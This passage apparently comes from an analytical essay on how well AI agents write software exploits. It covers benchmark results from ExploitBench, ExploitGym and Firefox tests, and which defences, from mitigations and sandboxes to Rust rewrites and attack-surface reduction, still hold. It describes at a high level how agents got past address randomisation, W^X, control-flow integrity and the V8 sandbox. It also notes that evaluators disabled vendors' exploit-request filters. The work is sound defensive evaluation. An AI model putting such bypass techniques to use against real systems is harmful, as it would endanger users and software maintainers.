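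The weaker models' results depended heavily on the type of flaw. They did best with flaws that made the engine mistake one type of data for another in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. The code involved in these flaws is small and mostly in one place. The weaker models built no primitives from compiler flaws, which require an agent to work out how several stages of optimisation interact and when the engine will compile a function. Mythos Preview succeeded with both types.

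#### The exploit that experts had set aside

In one case, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the public exploits for the same flaw depended on luck.

Seunghyun Lee, the benchmark's first author, had privately discussed the same plan with the original exploit's author, and they had dismissed it as too complex. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee wrote that the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly" without any public information about the technique.

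This is evidence against the objection, raised by the researcher whom Ptacek most respected, that models may be unable to reproduce techniques nobody has written down. It shows that an agent can successfully carry out a plan that experts considered impractical. Agents may have an advantage with such plans, since a person has to decide whether weeks of tedious work are worth the risk of failure. But this is one case, and two specialists had already thought of the idea, so it doesn't show that an agent can invent something beyond the reach of experts.

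### ExploitGym: 898 flaws in many programs

*ExploitGym* covers far more software. It includes 520 flaws in ordinary open-source programs, such as the video library FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default no patch. To prove success, it has to obtain a secret that it can read only by running code with privileges it was not given. A second AI agent then examines the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the assigned flaw. In a test of two such judges on 58 attempts, one agreed with human decisions on all of them and the other on 56.

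In the paper's main test, each agent had one two-hour attempt per flaw, with the main mitigations off. Mythos Preview exploited the assigned flaw in 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 15. If successes through other flaws also count, Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 36.

Mythos Preview solved 69 tasks through a flaw other than the assigned one. Sometimes the agent found a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. More rarely, it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for a new one. Some of these flaws may have been in the agent's training data, because the programs were old versions. Even so, these 69 solutions would be as useful to an attacker as the other 157.

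GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks through the assigned flaw. On the Linux kernel, it solved 22 tasks, compared with 12 for Mythos Preview and no more than one for any other model. *ExploitGym* treats kernel tasks as a particularly strong sign of ability, because other programs constantly disturb the kernel's memory, many of the flaws depend on exact timing, and a crash leaves few clues. The two leading models also solved rather different sets of tasks, so an attacker with access to both could exploit more flaws than with either alone.

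#### With the mitigations on

The researchers then switched on standard mitigations and repeated the tasks each agent had solved. The mitigations were address randomisation for all three groups, stack canaries for ordinary programs, the V8 sandbox for V8, and limits on which parts of the Linux kernel an ordinary program can reach.

| Successes without → with mitigations | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
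|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 | 38 → 2 |
| V8 | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 | 15 → 0 |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 1 → 1 |
| All | 157 → 45 | 120 → 21 | 54 → 3 |

Against mitigations that had been in wide use for years, only 29% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 6% of GPT-5.4's still worked, and none of those from the other four models, including Opus 4.6, did. This supports the view of Ptacek's friend at a large vendor that layered defences keep exploitation difficult. But stronger models had a larger share of exploits that still worked, which is what Ptacek would expect if each defence is one more puzzle for a model to solve.

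The agents mostly got past the mitigations with methods specialists already knew, as they had in Heelan's QuickJS tasks. Mythos Preview kept a larger share of its successes in V8 than elsewhere, which is surprising because V8 is so well defended. One likely reason is that a V8 exploit is itself a running program, so it can take measurements and adapt. Another is that some of the V8 flaws in the set were in the V8 sandbox itself.

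### Firefox 147: 181 exploits, mostly from two flaws

Anthropic's Firefox test grew out of its work with Mozilla in early 2026. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the flaws the model had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced two that worked in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview later produced 181 working exploits.

Newer models have improved further, though unevenly. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on this test, as well as on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5, but that its full successes rose only about halfway from Opus 4.8's level to Mythos 5's.

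ThreatCluster's *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, a copy of Anthropic's own account, explains that the model attacked a reduced, standalone version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. A separate system ran the finished exploit in a fresh copy of the engine to check whether it worked. The test had neither Firefox's process sandbox nor its privileged browser process, so a success corresponds at most to control of the process that handles a web page.

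The number 181 also overstates the breadth of Mythos Preview's exploits, because most of them came from two flaws. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the results in Anthropic's system card for the model, reports that it achieved at least partial success in 84% of attempts, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6. When Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws, Mythos Preview's overall success rate stayed at about 85%, but only 4.4% of attempts ended in full code execution.

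Mythos Preview achieved code execution through four different flaws, and Opus 4.6 through one. The jump from 2 to 181 is good evidence that Mythos Preview is far more reliable when a flaw is suitable, but the much smaller increase from one flaw to four is a better guide to how many Firefox flaws it could turn into exploits.

### What the tests leave out or distort

#### Memorised flaws

All the flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym are public, and a model may have read accounts of how to exploit some of them in training. ExploitBench's changing memory layouts stop an agent from passing with copied addresses, and ExploitGym's judges reject copies of published exploits, but neither safeguard stops a model from using techniques it remembers. Lee and Brumley saw agents use general methods evidently learned in training, but did not see them reproduce a known exploit word for word. Remembering such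 methods would also help an attacker, so it counts as real ability as long as the model can apply them to new flaws.

OpenAI tested this by building a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution in 39% of its attempts, compared with 100% on the older set. Memorisation may explain part of that gap, but the tests also differ. The new one counts only code execution and requires exploits to work in official releases of Chrome. OpenAI also warns that some of the new flaws may not permit code execution, whereas the 100% score suggests that all 41 older flaws do.

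A rate of 39% on flaws a few months old is still high, and no model could have reached it by memory alone. During the test, Astra also found and exploited two zero-days, which it could not have memorised.

#### The flaw comes with the task

Both benchmarks identify the flaw for the agent, so neither measures how well a model finds flaws. ExploitBench also supplies the patch, which often includes a small test that triggers the bug, while ExploitGym supplies a triggering input. Epoch AI warns against treating finding flaws and exploiting them as one ability. For example, in Anthropic's results, Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

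The help an agent gets makes a large difference to its score. With the V8 sandbox on in both benchmarks, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of 41 V8 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench and exploited 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. ExploitBench gave it the patch and three attempts, while ExploitGym withheld the patch, allowed two hours, and included many bugs that an automatic tool had reported and that may be impossible to exploit. Each percentage applies to that benchmark's collection of flaws and is weak evidence of how many V8 bugs in general an agent could exploit.

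Supplying the patch is realistic for attackers who watch for published fixes and target users who haven't yet updated. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built exploits from Firefox fixes for roughly $1,000 per exploit.

#### Agents that stop too soon

Time limits understate what some models can do. When *ExploitGym* extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all its successes within 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still adding new ones well after two hours. OpenAI found a similar effect on its fresh set of V8 flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% with fewer restrictions.

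Agents also give up before their time runs out. Opus 4.7 solved only seven ExploitGym tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, largely because it often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

This weakens an argument that Lee and Brumley made in May. Because most unsuccessful runs ended before the 300-turn limit, they concluded that the models lacked the necessary reasoning and would gain little from more turns. But an agent that stopped at turn 150 might have succeeded by turn 1,000 if it had continued.

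*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested what happens when agents keep working past the point where they would normally stop. It used two freely downloadable models and raised the limit to 2,000 turns. On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited, MiMo-V2.6-Pro demonstrated 32.4% of the 16 abilities when it was allowed to stop on its own. When the researchers kept it working and managed its record of earlier attempts more carefully, it reached 67.0%. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on the same flaws with 300 turns. A freely available model's score may therefore greatly understate what a patient attacker could get from it.

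The extra effort had steeply falling returns. The other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained an average of 1.57 abilities per run between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. It also later achieved about one in ten of the abilities it had ruled out as impossible, so those assessments were unreliable. Kang and colleagues' 67.0% figure for MiMo measures progress through all 16 abilities, not the share of flaws on which it ran its own code.

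#### Missing defences and missing stages

The V8 tests omit the renderer sandbox even when every available mitigation is on, so a perfect score doesn't show that an agent can build a full chain. No public benchmark described here measures how well an agent joins a V8 exploit to a sandbox escape. In the known Chrome chains, this was the step where the human contribution was hardest to judge.

The researchers also switched off or bypassed the filters that AI companies use to block requests for exploits, so the scores measure what the underlying models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in *ExploitGym*.

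Once an exploit works, a real attacker still has to get it to a victim, avoid detection, and often keep access after the first success. Lee and Brumley deliberately left these steps out. Their agents also knew the exact version of V8 they were attacking and had a copy to practise on, while a real attacker may have to guess which version a visitor uses.

The benchmarks offer hardly any evidence about network stacks. ExploitBench doesn't include any, and in ExploitGym's Linux tasks the agent's program is already running on the machine and tries to gain higher privileges. GPT-5.5's 22 kernel successes are therefore little evidence of whether it could attack a kernel by sending it network packets.

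## Which defences still hold when vulnerabilities are cheap?

Standard mitigations stopped most of the exploits that agents wrote in *ExploitGym*, but they stopped a smaller share of the stronger models' exploits. Some of these defences may only delay an attacker who has a better model or more money. Carlini and colleagues expect this to be true mainly of defences that make exploitation tedious, because language models running at scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that impose hard barriers to keep their value.

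A defence that only adds friction makes an attack more work, but the attacker doesn't need another vulnerability to get past it. On FreeBSD, for example, Mythos Preview had to split its attack over several requests, which a human expert could also have done, but more slowly.

A hard barrier blocks a technique no matter how much effort an attacker puts in, but the attacker may still reach the same goal with a different technique. One of Carlini and colleagues' examples is W^X, a rule that lets a program write to a piece of memory or run code from it, but never both. The rule stops attackers from running machine code that they put into a program's data. They can still run pieces of the program's existing code in a new order, which is how Mythos Preview took over FreeBSD.

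### A simple calculation

A small calculation illustrates why some defences weaken more than others when vulnerabilities are easy to find. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for any real browser.

Suppose an attacker knows of *N* flaws at one layer of defence and can turn each of them into the needed primitive with probability *p*. A single flaw fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The layer therefore falls with probability

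P(layer) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

To complete a chain, the attacker has to get through every layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of this is the product of their separate probabilities. For *k* layers that are all alike, that gives

P(chain) = [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]ᵏ

The table uses *p* = 0.02, which means that one flaw in fifty is useful.

| Flaws per layer | One layer falls | Three layers fall | Four layers fall |
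|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% | 16% |
| 100 | 87% | 65% | 57% |
| 200 | 98% | 95% | 93% |

A three-layer exploit chain almost never works when each layer has ten flaws, but it nearly always works when each has two hundred, even though the attacker is no better at exploiting any given flaw. Adding a fourth layer also helps much less when there are more flaws. It cuts the attacker's chance of success by more than four-fifths with ten flaws per layer, but only from 95% to 93% with two hundred.

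Friction lowers *p*. A mitigation that makes every flaw ten times less likely to be useful cuts the attacker's chance of completing the chain from 95% to about 4%, but finding ten times as many flaws brings it back to 95%. If *p* is zero at any layer, the chain fails no matter how many flaws the attacker finds.

Real projects differ widely in how many flaws they contain. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, an average of about 7.5 each, but it had reported 62 in Chrome. The total includes only findings that people had reviewed and reported, so the projects contained more.

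### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats each flaw as an independent chance, but flaws at one layer often fail for a shared reason. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.04 for every flaw at a layer or zero for all of them. The average is still 0.02, but two hundred flaws now break the layer only half the time, and three such layers all break only about 12% of the time. Finding more flaws hardly changes this, because half the time no flaw at a given layer will work.

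Dependence between layers can help the attacker instead. A single kernel flaw that a renderer can reach may defeat two layers at once, letting the attacker escape the sandbox and take full control of the machine. Attackers can also reuse what they learn from one target on the next. In August 2026 Calif presented a single strategy that gives an ordinary Android app root access on phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and several other makers. Once somebody has worked out such a strategy, *p* is higher for every later flaw that suits it.

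A finished exploit may also fail when someone uses it. If each of three stages works 80% of the time, the chain works about half the time. An attacker who can lure thousands of people to a web page can accept that, but one who gets a single try against a well-guarded target may not.

Detection matters mainly when the attacker is working against the real target, where the same formula gives the chance that repeated attempts raise an alarm. If each attempt has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, an attack that takes twenty attempts has a 64% chance of raising at least one. A defence that forces many attempts against the live system is therefore more useful than one that only adds hours of preparation, provided someone monitors the alarms.

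The most important omission is that barriers are software too, so an attacker can look for flaws in the barrier itself. A value of *p* = 0 describes only the flaws that the barrier confines. In practice, a hard barrier replaces the many flaws of a large program with the fewer flaws of the code that guards the boundary. How well the barrier holds depends on how small and correct that code is.

### The V8 sandbox and process isolation

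An attacker may have a hundred bugs in V8's compilers and still need a different kind of bug to escape the V8 sandbox.

Agents found such bugs in 2026, in ExploitBench and in the Chrome chains from XBOW and Anthropic. XBOW's escape exploited a mistake in Chrome's image-decoding code, so the sandbox's design may be sound even though the code around it has flaws. Defenders have to find every place where code outside the sandbox trusts data inside it, which is a much smaller job than removing every bug from V8.

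Process isolation confines an attacker who already controls a renderer. But a renderer can't work unless the browser process accepts some of its requests, and the code that checks these requests can have flaws.

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes such an error, a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. Google found it early that year by searching Chrome's code with an agent running on Gemini, its language model. A compromised renderer could have used the flaw to make the browser process read files on the user's computer. No memory has to leak between the processes, because the browser process is already allowed to read files and the renderer only has to get it to read the wrong ones.

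Memory separation between processes has thus held up better than the checks on messages between them. Agents are also good at searching those checks for flaws, whether they are working for attackers or defenders.

### Address randomisation

Carlini and colleagues also list KASLR, which randomises kernel addresses, as a hard barrier. On this view, an attacker can't get past it with patience alone and needs another flaw that reveals an address.

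The same researchers found that attackers often obtain that flaw. In one Linux exploit, Mythos Preview used one vulnerability to get past KASLR, another to read important kernel data and a third to make the decisive write. It also found a way past KASLR that required no memory error, using an address that the kernel exposes to ordinary programs by design.

Randomisation works by keeping memory addresses secret, so its strength depends on how many guesses an attacker gets. If a wrong guess crashes the machine, a remote attacker gets very few. In the October attack on Linux, failed attempts did not crash the server, so KASLR only slowed the attack. It could be nearly impossible to get past if the attacker were using a different flaw in the same kernel, where each failure crashes the machine.

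Carlini and colleagues are right to recommend keeping randomisation, but their classification is too simple. Defenders can strengthen randomisation by fixing information leaks and making failed exploit attempts easy to detect.

### Memory tagging

Memory tagging also depends on a secret label, which has four bits on Arm processors. A pointer that should not match the memory it accesses will therefore match by chance about one time in sixteen. Otherwise the program stops, which protects the data and may alert the defender. Tagging can catch both writes past the end of an object and the use of old pointers into memory that has since been reused.

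Memory tagging is weaker against an attacker who can learn the tags instead of guessing them, which is why V8's developers expected it to do little against malicious web pages. An attacker who can only send packets has far fewer ways to learn the tags, so tagging should protect a network stack better than a JavaScript engine.

The most ambitious use of the idea is Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), introduced in September 2025, which combines memory tagging in Apple's processors with changes to how the operating system allocates memory. TidBITS's *What Anthropic's Mythos and Project Glasswing Mean for Your Apple Devices* (2026) says that the new hardware protections, together with Apple's app review and sandboxing, put iPhones and iPads in about as good a position as any consumer device, though they are not invulnerable.

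On 27 July 2026, Calif published what it calls the first public bypass of MIE, on a Mac running macOS 26.4.1. Apple had introduced the defence about ten months earlier, so it lasted a long time for a year when agents were breaking other targets weekly. One bypass proves that MIE can be beaten, but is little help in estimating how many flaws MIE still makes useless to attackers. Exploits are also traded in secret, so someone may have bypassed MIE earlier without disclosing it.

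### Control-flow integrity

Control-flow integrity stops attackers from rearranging existing code, the technique they adopted in response to W^X. The agents in Heelan's QuickJS experiment still got past it by using known gaps in practical implementations.

Better implementations of control-flow integrity would close some of those gaps, but Dullien's warning about altered data would apply even to a perfect one, because data can determine which file a program opens. Control-flow integrity is a hard barrier against one kind of jump, but attackers seldom need that jump to reach their goal.

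Combining code in two languages, each reasonably well protected by itself, can also create a weakness that neither part has alone. *Cross-Language Attacks* (2022) examined programs in which control-flow integrity checks protect the C and C++ code while other parts are written in a memory-safe language. Firefox, for example, uses Rust for tasks such as calculating page styles and reading video metadata. The memory-safe code usually lacks these checks because developers assume nothing can corrupt its memory. But both parts share one memory, so an attacker can use a flaw in the C++ code to corrupt memory the Rust code uses, then take over through the unprotected Rust code.

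### Rewriting code in memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages prevent memory errors rather than making them harder to exploit, so they lower *N* in the calculation, not *p*. In Rust, the compiler rejects many unsafe uses of pointers, and the program checks others while it runs. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports that memory errors account for up to 70% of severe vulnerabilities in real software. A complete switch to memory-safe languages would therefore remove most of the vulnerabilities this field exploits.

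The case for switching to memory-safe languages was already strong before agents could write exploits. Google (2024) reviewed decades of work on memory errors and concluded that the industry still had no sustainable remedy at scale. The earliest approach, patching each flaw after someone found it, created continuing costs for software makers and left users exposed to undiscovered flaws. Both problems get worse as flaws become easier to find.

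The cost of rewriting working code held back the switch to memory-safe languages, but language models have lowered that cost. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to systematically translate widely used but poorly funded open-source libraries into Rust. Several smaller projects have begun.

Google used AI to help rewrite giflib, an old C library that reads GIF images, in Rust. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents this as a way to rewrite such components. The team tested the result with differential fuzzing, which feeds the same random inputs to the old and new versions and checks whether they behave differently. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version ran as fast as the original, but that people still had to supervise the translation. Image decoders are a sensible place to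 start because they process files from untrusted sources. Antipov's *C++ отправляют на заслуженный отдых* (2026) reports that Chromium's developers have built a common framework for moving their image decoders to Rust one at a time.

Calif, which spent most of 2026 publishing exploits, has also started fixing vulnerable code. *Rust in Peace*, which it published on 29 October, describes replacing vulnerable C++ components with Rust "one binding at a time". A binding is the connection through which code in one language calls code in another. A large program can keep running during this gradual replacement, but the new Rust parts sit next to old C++ for years, and *Cross-Language Attacks* warned about this arrangement.

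Larger components can be translated too. Kling (2026), who leads the development of a new browser called Ladybird, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to translate parts of its JavaScript engine. He chose fairly self-contained parts that a large public test suite already covered, decided the order and what the new code should look like, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. By contrast, WebRTC, the open-source code behind video calls in browsers, has one Rust component in production and keeps a C++ version of it in reserve.

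#### Where memory safety stops

Arvinte and Cornelius note that Rust's memory-safety guarantee holds only if a program and all its dependencies avoid code marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over responsibility from the compiler. Some software can't avoid it. Carlini and colleagues explain that a virtual machine monitor has to use raw pointers somewhere, because the hardware works only with them. Mythos Preview found a flaw in an unsafe operation of a memory-safe virtual machine monitor.

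Rust programmers who never write unsafe code still rely on libraries that contain it. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes how a Microsoft research group used an AI system to search Rust's core and standard libraries. The group found memory errors, including some that an ordinary, safe Rust program could trigger. They came from unsafe library code that failed to check something it relied on. Most Rust software depends on these libraries, so a flaw in them can affect a program even if its own code has no mistakes.

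The benefit remains despite this, because the "unsafe" label shows reviewers where to look. A program with a few hundred lines of unsafe code also gives an attacker much less to exploit than one with millions of lines of C++.

Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic errors, however, including those behind V8's compiler bugs. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found several ways to bypass logins completely in web applications, and mistakes in cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates. In July, Calif published an exploit that uses only logic errors to give an ordinary Windows user full control, and it works every time. Memory tagging, address randomisation and control-flow integrity don't stop such an attack either. Attackers will probably use logic errors more as memory errors become rarer, but nobody yet knows whether they can build full browser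 chains from logic errors as easily as from memory errors.

### Proving that code is safe

Formal verification goes further and proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. It is the closest thing to *p* = 0 that software offers, but for decades it took too much work for all but a few small programs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code that computers run, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly.

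Nine years earlier, Dullien had proved a property of a small password server whose code fits on a few pages. Extending such proofs to 123 real libraries is a big step, and the same kind of model that writes exploits did it. Each proof covers only the chosen property. Proving that a library never writes outside its own memory does not rule out the library leaking a secret or a bug in the program that calls it. Browsers and kernels are also far larger than these libraries and consist of many parts that rely on one another to behave correctly.

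### Removing what attackers can reach

An easier way to lower *N* is to keep attackers away from code they have no reason to touch. Rohlf (2026), at Anthropic, argues for this approach in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*. Fixing one vulnerability, even a critical one, reveals nothing about those that remain. Putting code out of reach protects against all its flaws at once, including any that attackers are already using in secret, without defenders having to find them first.

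Rohlf's team had Claude examine 25 open-source projects and reported 493 issues. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic set Claude on 25 open-source projects and it found 493 flaws*, Claude went through more than five million lines of code and listed over 17,000 configuration options, of which 3,842 affected a security control. Most of the issues are places where an attacker can reach more than the developers intended, or where settings combine in a way that weakens a protection, rather than vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

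Eleven of the projects were meant to serve only logged-in users, but all eleven had code that people could reach without logging in. Claude counted 93 such unnecessary openings. Anthropic did not consider these openings immediately exploitable, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*. They matter because anyone on the network, not just account holders, can reach any flaw behind them.

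The findings about settings were worse. Claude found 162 security-related combinations of settings that the software accepted without a warning, and 94 of them switched off a security control. In one program, an administrator who required every visitor to present a certificate could unknowingly let everybody in by setting another option. That conflict was 21 years old. An attacker needs no exploit to get past a control that is off, so hard barriers exist only where someone has switched them on.

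Reducing exposure also takes care. In OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely, strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental cryptographic algorithm, even on servers whose administrators had excluded it. The developers moved the check for excluded algorithms earlier, and Claude then found two gaps in the new arrangement.

Thomas Dullien, who writes as Halvar Flake and has spent his career studying what makes flaws exploitable, commented on Anthropic's work that "attack surface reduction is the one thing that reliably works." The remark fits his theory of weird machines. Code that an attacker can't reach adds no instructions to the weird machine, whereas a mitigation leaves the machine intact and makes it harder to program. His remark is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic counted exposures in its review without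 testing how many attacks removing them would prevent.

Others reached the same advice from particular cases. Calif found Squidbleed, a flaw dating from 1997 in Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages for a network. SC Media's *Reducing Attack Surface & Evaluating Efficiency in Agents* (2026) concludes from this flaw that removing code is one of the best security measures in any language, followed by turning off uncommon features and very old protocols by default. In August, Calif described three exploits that take over FreeBSD's kernel remotely, before any login, through one TCP port. FreeBSD's developers chose to document the problem rather than fix it, so administrators can only close the port or restrict who can reach it.

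Software makers sometimes expose more code, as Go's developers did when they enabled multipath TCP by default. Some code also has to stay exposed, because a browser that doesn't run JavaScript can't show most of the web.

### Do layers keep exploitation hard, or only raise the price?

In terms of the calculation, Ptacek and his friend at the large vendor disagree about what one more layer costs the attacker.

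If each flaw has a 2% chance of breaking a layer (*p* = 0.02), an attacker has to try 50 flaws on average to break one. Attackers who work on the layers separately, as XBOW did, need about 150 flaws for three layers and 200 for four. The fourth layer therefore increases the number of flaws they need by only a third, which supports Ptacek's position.

Linux's layered defences held in April 2026, but a newer model had broken through them by October. The layers were hard for earlier models to break, which gave defenders some months of protection. However, the agents kept improving while most of the layers stayed the same.

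In Ptacek's view, an attacker still needs a usable flaw at every layer, so defenders should concentrate their effort on one layer. If three layers have two hundred flaws each and the attacker succeeds 95% of the time, adding a fourth layer of the same quality lowers the success rate to 93%. Removing half the flaws at all three layers instead lowers it to 65%. Cutting one layer to ten flaws and leaving the other two alone lowers it to 18%, and requires removing fewer flaws than halving all three.

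In a browser, the boundaries around the V8 sandbox and the renderer are natural candidates for that one strong layer, because the code that guards them is small compared with the rest of the browser. A network stack usually has no sandbox around it to strengthen. Administrators can turn off optional features, but the core of TCP has to stay reachable. Of the measures discussed here, only rewriting that core or proving it correct could remove its flaws before anyone finds them.

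## Does cheap discovery use up the supply of vulnerabilities?

A cheap search can use up the flaws that one model is able to find, but a stronger model may then find many more. OpenAI searched the Linux kernel in July 2026 and again in October. The second search used a better model and found more than five times as many exploitable flaws, even though developers had been fixing the kernel since the first search.

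Defenders and attackers can run the same searches, so who benefits depends largely on how many flaws there are. If a program has 200 serious flaws, its maintainers can pay for a search, fix the flaws it finds and leave attackers very little to find. If it has 20,000, fixing 200 removes only 1% of them, and an attacker will still easily find others.

An attacker may still find a usable flaw after the maintainers have fixed most of them. If the maintainers have fixed 90% of the flaws and an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the maintainers have fixed 99%, the chance is about 10%. The attacker does much worse if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because the maintainers will already have fixed most of what the attacker finds.

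### The debate before language models

Researchers usually justified looking for flaws by arguing that each one they reported left one fewer for attackers. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether the data supported this. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, and many machines stay unpatched for months. If no attacker would ever have found the flaw, publication only does harm.

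Rescorla concluded that disclosing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (*C*_priv + *C*_pub) > *C*_pub

Here *p* is the probability that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw later, *C*_priv is the damage done while only a few attackers know about it, and *C*_pub is the damage done after publication. If *p* is one half, disclosure reduces expected damage only when *C*_priv is greater than *C*_pub. Rescorla expected *C*_priv to be smaller, since few attackers would be involved.

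The value of *p* depends on the supply of flaws. If people only ever find a small share of a program's flaws, they are unlikely to rediscover a particular one. Rescorla therefore looked for signs that the supply was running out. If a program has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, new discoveries should become rarer as the program ages.

Rescorla used a public vulnerability database to check four systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a clear decline in the rate at which flaws were discovered. He then grouped flaws from many programs by the year in which they first appeared in released software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a convincing decline. He claimed that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and so gave no good evidence that the effort to find flaws was improving the software.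 This doesn't prove that the supply is inexhaustible.

Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. He thought experts in a field tend to think alike. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question that researchers had studied too little.

#### OpenBSD's falling rate

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful result for OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine*. They traced each flaw through the project's history to find when it entered the code, a more precise method than Rescorla's database allowed. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the version released in May 1998. People reported 58 of these older flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second.

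Ozment and Schechter fitted seven statistical models to the intervals between reports, and one fitted acceptably. It estimated that people had found 67.6% of the flaws in the 1998 code, leaving about 40. The expected wait for the next report had grown from about 20 days to about 42. Progress was slow, however, since half of the older flaws discovered took at least 2.6 years to find.

The estimate also depended on the data. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had analysed a smaller set of OpenBSD flaws and found a faster decline. A note later added to that paper says that in the larger set the decline starts later and is slower.

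Later work found the same general trend in OpenBSD, but not in all software. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added nine years of Firefox data, and concluded that both had become more secure. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no significant rise or fall in security bugs across a large group of projects, although individual projects had strong trends in one direction or the other.

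A fall in the number of reports is weak evidence by itself that vulnerabilities are running out, because fewer people may have been looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or how skilfully. They suggested that the cost of finding a flaw might be a better measure of security than the number of reports. Nobody could measure that cost well in 2005, but a company that runs agents can now calculate it from what it spends on them.

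Cheap searches also weaken Rescorla's case against disclosure. If an attacker can run the same model as the person who found a flaw, *p* may be much higher than it was in 2004. As *p* approaches 1, his condition is met whenever secret attacks would do appreciable damage. Reporting the flaw can then be worthwhile even if thousands of others remain.

### Estimating the supply from overlap

The overlap between the flaws found in two searches of the same program gives an estimate of the total number of flaws. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second.

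Suppose the first search finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both. If the searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find, the second search should find the same share of the first search's flaws as of all flaws. The total *N* is therefore roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

As an illustration with invented numbers, take searches that find 100 and 80 flaws:

| Flaws found by both | Estimated total | Left after fixing everything found |
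|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 × 80 / 4 = 2,000 | 1,824 |
| 40 | 100 × 80 / 40 = 200 | 60 |

The maintainers have removed 70% of the supply if there are 40 shared flaws, but have barely reduced it if there are only 4. The estimate based on 4 shared flaws is also much less certain, since finding 2 or 8 by chance would change the estimated total to 4,000 or 1,000.

#### Why the estimate is usually too low

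Flaws differ in how easy they are to find, and both searches will tend to find the easy ones. They then share many flaws even if a large number of harder ones remain. Another invented example shows how large the error can be:

| Kind of flaw | Number | Chance that a search finds each one | Found by each search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 60% | 60 | 36 |
| Hard | 1,900 | 2% | 38 | About 1 |
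| All | 2,000 | – | 98 | About 37 |

The formula gives 98 × 98 / 37, or about 260 flaws, when there are 2,000. If the same flaws are easy for both searches to find, the estimate comes out near *N* / (1 + *c*²), where *N* is the true number of flaws and *c* is the standard deviation of their chances of being found, divided by the average chance. The estimate therefore misses more flaws when those chances are more uneven.

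Two agents that use the same model probably make the underestimate worse, since they are likely to overlook the same vulnerabilities. The formula can also overestimate the supply. If one search covers a browser's JavaScript engine and the other its sandbox, they will find almost none of the same vulnerabilities, and the estimate will be enormous.

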